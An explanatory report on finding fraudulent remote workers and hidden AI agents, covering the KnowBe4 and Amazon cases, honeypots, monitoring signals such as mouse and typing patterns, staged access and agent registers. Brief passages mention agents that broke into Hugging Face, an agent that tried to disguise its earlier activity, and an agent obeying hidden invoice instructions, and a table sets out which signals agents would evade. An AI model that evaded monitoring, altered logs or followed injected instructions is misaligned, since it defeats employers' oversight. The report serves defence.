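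Checks that collect passport images and face scans also put applicants' privacy at risk. The employer has to protect these records because a thief could use them to create more personas, and applicants cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Some places regulate this collection. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans.

Strict checks can also make it easier to defraud job seekers. If real employers often ask for a passport photograph and a face scan before a first conversation, applicants will be less suspicious when a criminal does the same. Fortune mentions a woman who lost thousands of dollars after an interview with a fake recruiter. Its article also warns companies against making it harder for legitimate candidates to apply.

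Compulsory attendance could be the most burdensome check, because it can undo the advantages of remote hiring. An employer that requires every candidate to visit loses some who live far away, care for relatives or can't easily travel. One visit by a finalist is a much smaller burden than the daily commute that the Tokyo company required, especially if the employer pays for the trip. Losowsky would have collected hundreds of passports to fill a single vacancy if he had asked everyone who answered his advertisement for one, but he would have needed only one passport if he had waited until he was ready to make an offer.

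## Which controls after hiring would detect or contain an AI agent

A person can pass every pre-hire check and then let an AI agent use her account from her first day. Her employer can then only monitor what the account does and limit what it can access. Fedora noticed an AI agent using a contributor's account because its work was erratic, but the best-documented cases of employers finding impostors on their staff involve humans.

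### How KnowBe4 and Amazon found their impostors

KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff in security, hired a North Korean as a principal software engineer in 2024. Its founder, Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, gives this account:

- During hiring: KnowBe4 interviewed the applicant by video on four occasions and judged that he matched his photo, which was a stock picture altered with AI. A background check on the stolen American identity found nothing wrong.
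- July 15, 9:55 p.m.: Security software on his new Mac began raising alerts. He had used a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to download malware, and was tampering with the laptop's session history.
- The next few minutes: The security team asked him what was going on. He said he had been following a router guide to fix a slow connection. He claimed to be unavailable for a call, then stopped replying.
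- About 10:20 p.m.: The team quarantined the laptop.
- Afterwards: KnowBe4 shared its data with the FBI and the security company Mandiant, and learned that he was a North Korean IT worker.

KnowBe4 (2024) said in answers published after the story spread that its security tools blocked the malware, which was designed to steal data saved in web browsers, before it ran. The man's account gave him little beyond email, Slack and Zoom. The laptop held no company data, and new staff could not reach code, customer data or cloud systems until they finished onboarding. KnowBe4 would therefore have lost little even if nobody had seen the alerts that night.

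The company caught him so quickly because he loaded malware. Sjouwerman explains that these workers normally do the job and collect the pay. An impostor, human or AI, who had not loaded malware would have finished the training and received more access. KnowBe4 now ships laptops for new US employees only to a nearby UPS shop, which requires photo ID for pickup.

heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* relays what Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, told Bloomberg about how the company caught an impostor. Amazon had outsourced an administrator's job to a staffing agency, which thought it had hired someone in Arizona. Security software on the worker's laptop raised an alarm because his keystrokes reached Amazon's servers with a delay of 110 milliseconds, when a few dozen would have been normal. Amazon watched him for a few days, obtained his job application, found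 patterns it knew from other North Korean applicants, and dismissed him. He had no access to relevant data.

The laptop was in a woman's home, and heise's description of her case matches Christina Chapman's. If she was Chapman, Amazon must have found the worker by October 2023, when agents searched Chapman's house. However, ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* presents the case as recent.

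The delay is consistent with a worker in northeastern China. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and Arizona is roughly 10,000 kilometers from the Chinese cities near North Korea, so a round trip takes at least 100 milliseconds. But neither article explains how the software measured the delay, and a poor home connection could also cause one, so Amazon was right to investigate further before acting. Schmidt also said the company wouldn't have found the man if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans. An employer that looks only for North Koreans could similarly overlook an AI agent.

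### What operatives did on monitored machines

Two investigations observed suspected North Korean workers on honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do. In the first, published in December 2025, Heiner García of the research group NorthScan posed as an American developer willing to lend his identity and laptops. *Smile, You're on Camera*, which he wrote with Mauro Eldritch of the security firm BCA LTD, describes how a recruiter called Aaron offered him 20 percent of the salary for attending interviews, or 10 percent for the use of his personal details and a laptop. The laptops were in fact virtual machines from ANY.RUN, a malware-analysis company, and Eldritch could watch every click and crash the machines at will.

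Aaron began each session in much the same way. He connected through AnyDesk, a remote-desktop program, ran a report on the machine's hardware and searched the web for "where is my location". He used Astrill, a VPN (a service that hides where someone is connecting from) popular with North Korean workers. Once, a second operator, "Assassin", logged in to the same machine from the same internet address. Aaron also synced his personal Google account with the browser, the kind of mistake that exposed the Nisos cell.

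*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (Eldritch and García, August 2026) describes the second investigation, in which the researchers invented a cryptocurrency company and hired three developers. The second and third each came on a colleague's recommendation. One of the three said he lived in Texas but sent a California driver's license and details of a New York bank account. The license image carried a hidden watermark from Google's Gemini, which he had used to alter it. Another sent a license in someone else's name. Aaron also applied, but he would not show a photo ID until the company had paid him for a month, and he never started.

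The three worked on monitored virtual desktops. They shared login codes through a website and relied heavily on ChatGPT for code and for basic questions about the assignment. One panicked in a daily meeting when his translation software apparently failed just before his turn to speak.

These recordings are unusually direct evidence of what operatives do once they have a job, but the researchers provoked some of the behavior by cutting the network, hiding the mouse cursor and blaming the operatives for crashes the researchers had caused. ANY.RUN also sells the monitoring technology. Still, the operatives used the same remote-desktop tools, VPN and opening commands in both investigations, so an employer that looks for these has a reasonable chance of catching others.

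An AI agent would be less likely to leave such traces. The people in the 2026 honeypot were still asking a model for help and pasting in its answers. An agent doing the whole job would not need a translation tool for the daily meeting, and it would have no personal Google account to sync by accident.

### What each signal measures

Most signals employers monitor show that a worker is somewhere else or that several people are involved. Only a few help show whether the worker is human. In the table, a local agent runs on the employer's laptop, even if it sends questions to a model on another company's servers. A cloud agent runs on a remote computer and uses the laptop or the account over the internet.

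| Signal | What it can reveal | Would a local agent show it? | Would a cloud agent show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop delivery to an address not on the worker's ID | False identity | Yes, if a facilitator takes delivery elsewhere | Yes, if a facilitator takes delivery elsewhere |
| Remote-control software or hardware | Distance | No | Yes, if it works through the laptop |
| Foreign or VPN internet address | Distance | No | Only if it bypasses the laptop |
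| Typing delay | Distance | No | Probably not from a data center in the same country |
| Activity at unusual hours | Distance, or non-human work if it never stops | Only if nobody limits its hours | Only if nobody limits its hours |
| Several people on one account, or one device for several accounts | Several operators, or one operator with several personas | Only if agents share accounts or devices | Only if agents share accounts or devices |
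| Matching or frequently changed payroll details | False identity | Yes, if a fraudster collects the pay | Yes, if a fraudster collects the pay |
| Mouse and keyboard patterns | Non-human work | Often | Often |

Remote-control software is one of the easier signs to check for, because the employer manages the laptop. According to Microsoft's June 2025 detection guide, *Jasper Sleet*, fraudulent remote workers typically install such software as soon as they receive the laptop and run it alongside a VPN. Microsoft warns that its alerts for this software can have innocent causes, because many IT departments use the same programs for support.

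Remote-control hardware is harder to find. Microsoft's *Imposter for hire* describes a case in which the users of four accounts had connected their work computers to PiKVMs, an inexpensive make of the KVM devices that laptop farms use. The devices bypassed the usual security software, and the users took sensitive data through them. An employer can look for unfamiliar hardware attached to a laptop, and a cloud agent that used such a device would leave the same evidence.

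Sign-in records can show that an account is being used from distant places, or that one person may be operating several accounts. Someone who signs in from Ohio and an hour later from Shenyang either has lent out her account or is using a VPN. In *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet's Insider Access Campaign*, Agarwal and Jamodkar (2025) found that a single device had repeatedly approved logins for several employees' accounts at the same company. Real colleagues normally each use their own phone or security key. The investigation led Microsoft to send customers more than 200 warnings.

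The reverse pattern, many logins to one account from several countries in a short time, suggests that several people are sharing one job. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) recommends watching for this and for software that lets someone attend several calls at once, which a person with several jobs might need. An agent could work ten jobs without showing either sign by running a separate copy, with its own account, for each job.

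Employers can use payroll details to trace who profits from the work, but can learn little from them about who does it. The FBI advises employers to look for workers who share bank information or often change banks, since banks may be closing their accounts. These checks would work just as well against a fraudster using agents as against one using programmers. They would not detect a genuine employee who lets an agent do her job, because the wages go to her own account.

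Such an employee in Ohio might run an agent on the laptop her employer sent to her home. If her address matched her driver's license, her internet connection was local, and the agent worked only during office hours, nothing in the first seven rows of the table would flag her. Even an agent running in the cloud could pass Amazon's test. A data center in Virginia is about 3,000 kilometers from Arizona, which would add only about 30 milliseconds, within the range that heise describes as normal.

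### Signals of non-human work

Mouse movements provide the strongest experimental evidence for telling agents from people. When someone moves a mouse to a button, the computer registers a stream of small movements. An agent controlling a browser through an automation interface can click the button without moving the pointer there first. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two measurements were enough to catch every agent it tested, including those set up to evade detection: how often the mouse produced any signal, and how often the pointer jumped straight to a click. More than 99 percent of the sessions the detector labeled as agents were agents.

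A detection rate alone can mislead. A detector that measured the straightness of the cursor's path also caught every agent, but only because it labeled everyone an agent, and two thirds of those labels were wrong.

The study attributes the signal to the automation interface rather than to how an agent thinks, so an agent whose commands reached the computer as ordinary mouse movements might escape detection. The results also come from web browsers, while a programmer spends much of the day typing in a code editor, which leaves fewer mouse movements to measure.

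*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026), which examines devices that pose as keyboards, measures typing rhythm by how long each key stays down and the gap before the next key press. It distinguishes checking whether the typist is a particular person from checking whether the typist is human. An employer that wanted to know whether a new hire had handed her job to someone else would need the first check, and a sample of her typing taken when it was sure she was at the keyboard. To find an agent, it could use the second check, which needs no sample from her. But much of a programmer's text now arrives through autocomplete, pasting or an approved AI tool, so it lacks a human typing rhythm even when an honest person is in charge.

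Any such signal may also become less reliable over time. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), written for scientists worried that AI was answering their surveys, describes human typing and mouse patterns as hard for agents to imitate consistently, but notes that newer models were already varying their mouse movements. It also recommends recording how often participants switch windows, which can expose a person copying from a chatbot. At a company that allows chatbots, this check would also flag many honest programmers.

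Comparing an employee's supervised and unsupervised work may prove more durable. In *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025), Schmidt says that fraudulent workers write code of "markedly lower" quality in the office than remotely. The comparison measures how much someone depends on hidden help, so it should work whether the helper is a freelancer or an AI agent. However, Schmidt gives no figures, and according to heise, Amazon had found no North Koreans among its direct employees, so he may be generalizing from a few contractors. Genuine employees might also do worse when supervised because they are nervous.

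### Limits that apply to any insider

An employer can limit the damage an account could do even if it doesn't know who or what is using the account. The most general way is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work requires. The FBI recommends disabling local administrator accounts, which let a user change almost anything on a laptop, and restricting who may install remote-desktop programs. It also reports that North Korean workers have copied whole code repositories to personal accounts, but acknowledges that other developers often do this too. If developers can open only the repositories they need, the company has less reason to work out why someone copied one.

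Employers can also widen access over time. The FBI advises giving a new hire no access to any system until the background check is complete, and KnowBe4 also kept trainees away from its products and data. This limits what an impostor can take in the first days, when the employer knows least about them.

The company can require a second person to approve the most sensitive changes. A developer could write a change to the payment system, for example, but not release it until a colleague had read and accepted it. This fails if the colleague doesn't read carefully, as when Fedora's maintainers accepted an agent's questionable code. It also fails if the developer and the reviewer are working together. Eldritch and García warn that several operatives at one company could approve one another's changes, and in their honeypot each new hire had brought in the next. A second AI agent isn't a safe substitute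 for a human reviewer, because copies of the same model may overlook the same fault. The reviewer should be a person who had no part in hiring the developer and who will be held accountable for the decision.

Hardware-bound login prevents someone from using an account with only a password or a copied code. According to Kell, Amazon's staff need a device the company trusts, a physical security key and a PIN. The operatives in the 2026 honeypot could share one-time codes through a website, but they couldn't have shared a physical key that way. A facilitator could still plug the key into a laptop in Arizona and touch it when required, so the key shows that someone is near the laptop but not who is doing the work. It makes an agent without any human help much less practical, especially if the employer requires a new touch before every sensitive action, but it wouldn't hinder the employee in Ohio.

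Agarwal and Jamodkar warn that a malicious insider can keep access after a password reset, because existing sessions often remain valid. To remove a worker, an employer therefore has to end those sessions and cancel any other credentials, including ones the worker created for programs. Otherwise an agent could keep working in an account that its manager believes is closed.

It is less clear how soon to act on a suspicion. Microsoft advises keeping an investigation within a small, trusted group and avoiding hasty steps that could alert the worker's accomplices. Amazon watched its contractor for days, while KnowBe4 confronted its new engineer within minutes. Waiting may help an employer find other impostors, but it is riskier with agents that work as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face. An employer that has restricted the account can watch for longer with less risk.

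### A remote developer's first 90 days

Suppose a company sells booking software to medical clinics and has 40 code repositories and a live database with the appointments of 200,000 patients. It hires a remote developer. The company could realistically give her the same permissions as her teammates on her first morning (loose access) or grant them as her work requires (staged access).

| Period | Loose access | Staged access |
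|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 7 | All 40 repositories, the live database, administrator rights on the laptop and the right to release software | Email, video calls, a few chat channels and training |
| Days 8 to 30 | No change | One repository and a test database of invented patients. A colleague approves every change |
| Days 31 to 90 | No change | Three repositories. She can see live records only to fix a specific fault, for a few hours at a time |
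| After day 90 | No change | What her role needs, after a second identity check and a day's work in person. A colleague still approves releases |

Under loose access, an impostor who wanted to steal data could copy all 40 repositories and 200,000 patients' records on the first day. Staged access would limit him to his colleagues' names and anything they had written that he could read. Even that might help him, because people paste passwords into chats. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Jasper Sleet uses fake IT worker identities to infiltrate cloud* includes shared files, email and payroll systems in its list of what these workers reach once hired, so the first stage should also exclude old conversations and shared folders.

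If the company discovered the impostor on day 25, under staged access it would have to inspect only one repository. Under loose access, it would have to inspect all 40 and might have to notify 200,000 patients. The difference could matter more with an AI agent because it could search every repository for passwords in an afternoon, while a person would probably start with the ones that looked promising.

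The arrangement would also limit the damage from an agent that meant no harm. If the developer was genuine but had secretly given her job to an agent, the agent might delete a table of appointments while trying to fix a fault. During the first month, those appointments would be invented. Under loose access, they could be real, and patients might turn up at clinics that weren't expecting them.

Staged access would hardly affect an impostor who only wanted a salary. He would write code for the one repository he could open, and the company would pay him the same amount. Staged access therefore doesn't stop wages from going to North Korea or keep the company from possibly breaching sanctions.

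It would also do little to stop a patient thief if access widened automatically. An operative would have to work for a month before seeing any live records and for three months before getting regular access to them, but a fraudster could leave agents working in a hundred jobs until that access began on day 91. The last stage in the example therefore requires a second identity check and a day's work in person. The FBI similarly advises verifying remote workers' identities throughout their employment. The visit would not expose a skilled employee who had handed her work to an agent, but it would stop a fraudster who had no one to send in the agent's place.

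These controls would mainly take up colleagues' time. If the developer finished four changes a week and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 12 hours between day 8 and day 90. Many software teams already review all code, so the controls would add less work for them. The delays might be more annoying. A developer who has to wait until morning for permission to see a live record can't fix a clinic's booking system at midnight, so the company would need someone on call to approve urgent requests.

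### Separate identities for declared agents

A company that installs an agent knows from the start that it isn't human, so it can give the agent an identity designed for agents. Amazon extended Midway, its login system, to identify both an agent and the action a person has authorized it to take. Kell reports that an agent in Amazon's robotics division shouldn't have access to the retail division. Schmidt describes an agent acting for someone as a human and a software service "both together".

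Such an arrangement starts with a register, where the company would record each agent's purpose, which systems it may use, when its access expires and which person is responsible for it. When that person leaves, someone else has to take over, or the agent's access should end. The accounts department where Maria works might register an agent that matches invoices to orders, with her manager as the responsible person.

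If Maria asked the agent to process the day's invoices, the login system would issue it a one-hour credential that only lets it read invoices and prepare payments. If a fraudulent invoice contained hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details, the agent might try to obey, but the system would refuse because the credential doesn't cover that action. A thief who copied the credential that evening would find that it had expired, whereas a permanent password could still let the thief in months later.

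The log would record the agent, Maria's request and the refused attempt separately. It should be stored where the agent can't edit it, because an agent in AISI's test tried to make its earlier activity look harmless.

Formal standards for agents are less developed than those for people. NIST's three levels of identity assurance apply to people who open accounts, and they don't cover how a company should identify software that acts for an employee. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents and invited comments. The paper set no requirements, and neither did the guidance that five countries' cybersecurity agencies issued that May. Companies can already use OAuth, a common standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Its credentials can be set to expire, but the standard doesn't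 specify which permissions an agent needs or who is responsible when one agent passes a task to another.

Registration covers only the agents that people register, and most organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had recently found agents they hadn't known about. A long approval process would probably leave more agents unregistered, because an employee who can start an agent under her own login in five minutes has little reason to wait three weeks for an official one. Registering a capable agent also doesn't ensure that it stays within its limits, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were ones OpenAI knew about.

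### Surveillance of honest staff

Almost everyone an employer monitors after hiring will be a genuine employee. Records of typing, mouse movements and working hours can reveal that an employee is taking breaks, has developed shaky hands, or is awake at night with a sick child. A manager could also easily use records collected for security to judge how hard people work.

A detector trained on the pointer movements of people who use a mouse could flag some honest employees every day. Those who can't use a mouse may control the computer by voice or with a switch, and their pointer may jump straight to a button, as a browser agent's does. Unusual hours and a camera that stays off are also poor grounds for suspicion, because a parent or an employee with a chronic illness may have good reasons for both.

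An employer can reduce this intrusion by collecting less data. Software can measure the delay between keystrokes without recording which keys someone pressed, and the employer can delete the timings after a few days unless they trigger an alert. It can also tell staff what it measures and keep the data from their managers. Another option is to rely more on containment, which requires far less information about people. Amazon's security keys and KnowBe4's restricted accounts would have worked without any data on how people type.

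### Impostors who do nothing unusual

Some employers have told Microsoft that North Korean workers were among their most talented staff. Such a worker has no reason to load malware, and his manager has no complaint to prompt an investigation. If he also lives in the right country and works alone, most of the signals in the table will be absent. A capable AI agent running on a genuine employee's laptop would be even harder to find, and its good work would give the employee's manager a reason not to investigate.

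Restrictions work less well against an insider whose job requires sensitive access. Someone has to release the software, administer the servers and repair the live database, and the company may well give this work to a new developer who has performed well for 90 days. It can still require a colleague's approval for each release and limit how many records one account can read in an hour. These controls would force a thief to work slowly or find an accomplice, though a patient thief could take a lot of data over a year while staying within the hourly limit.
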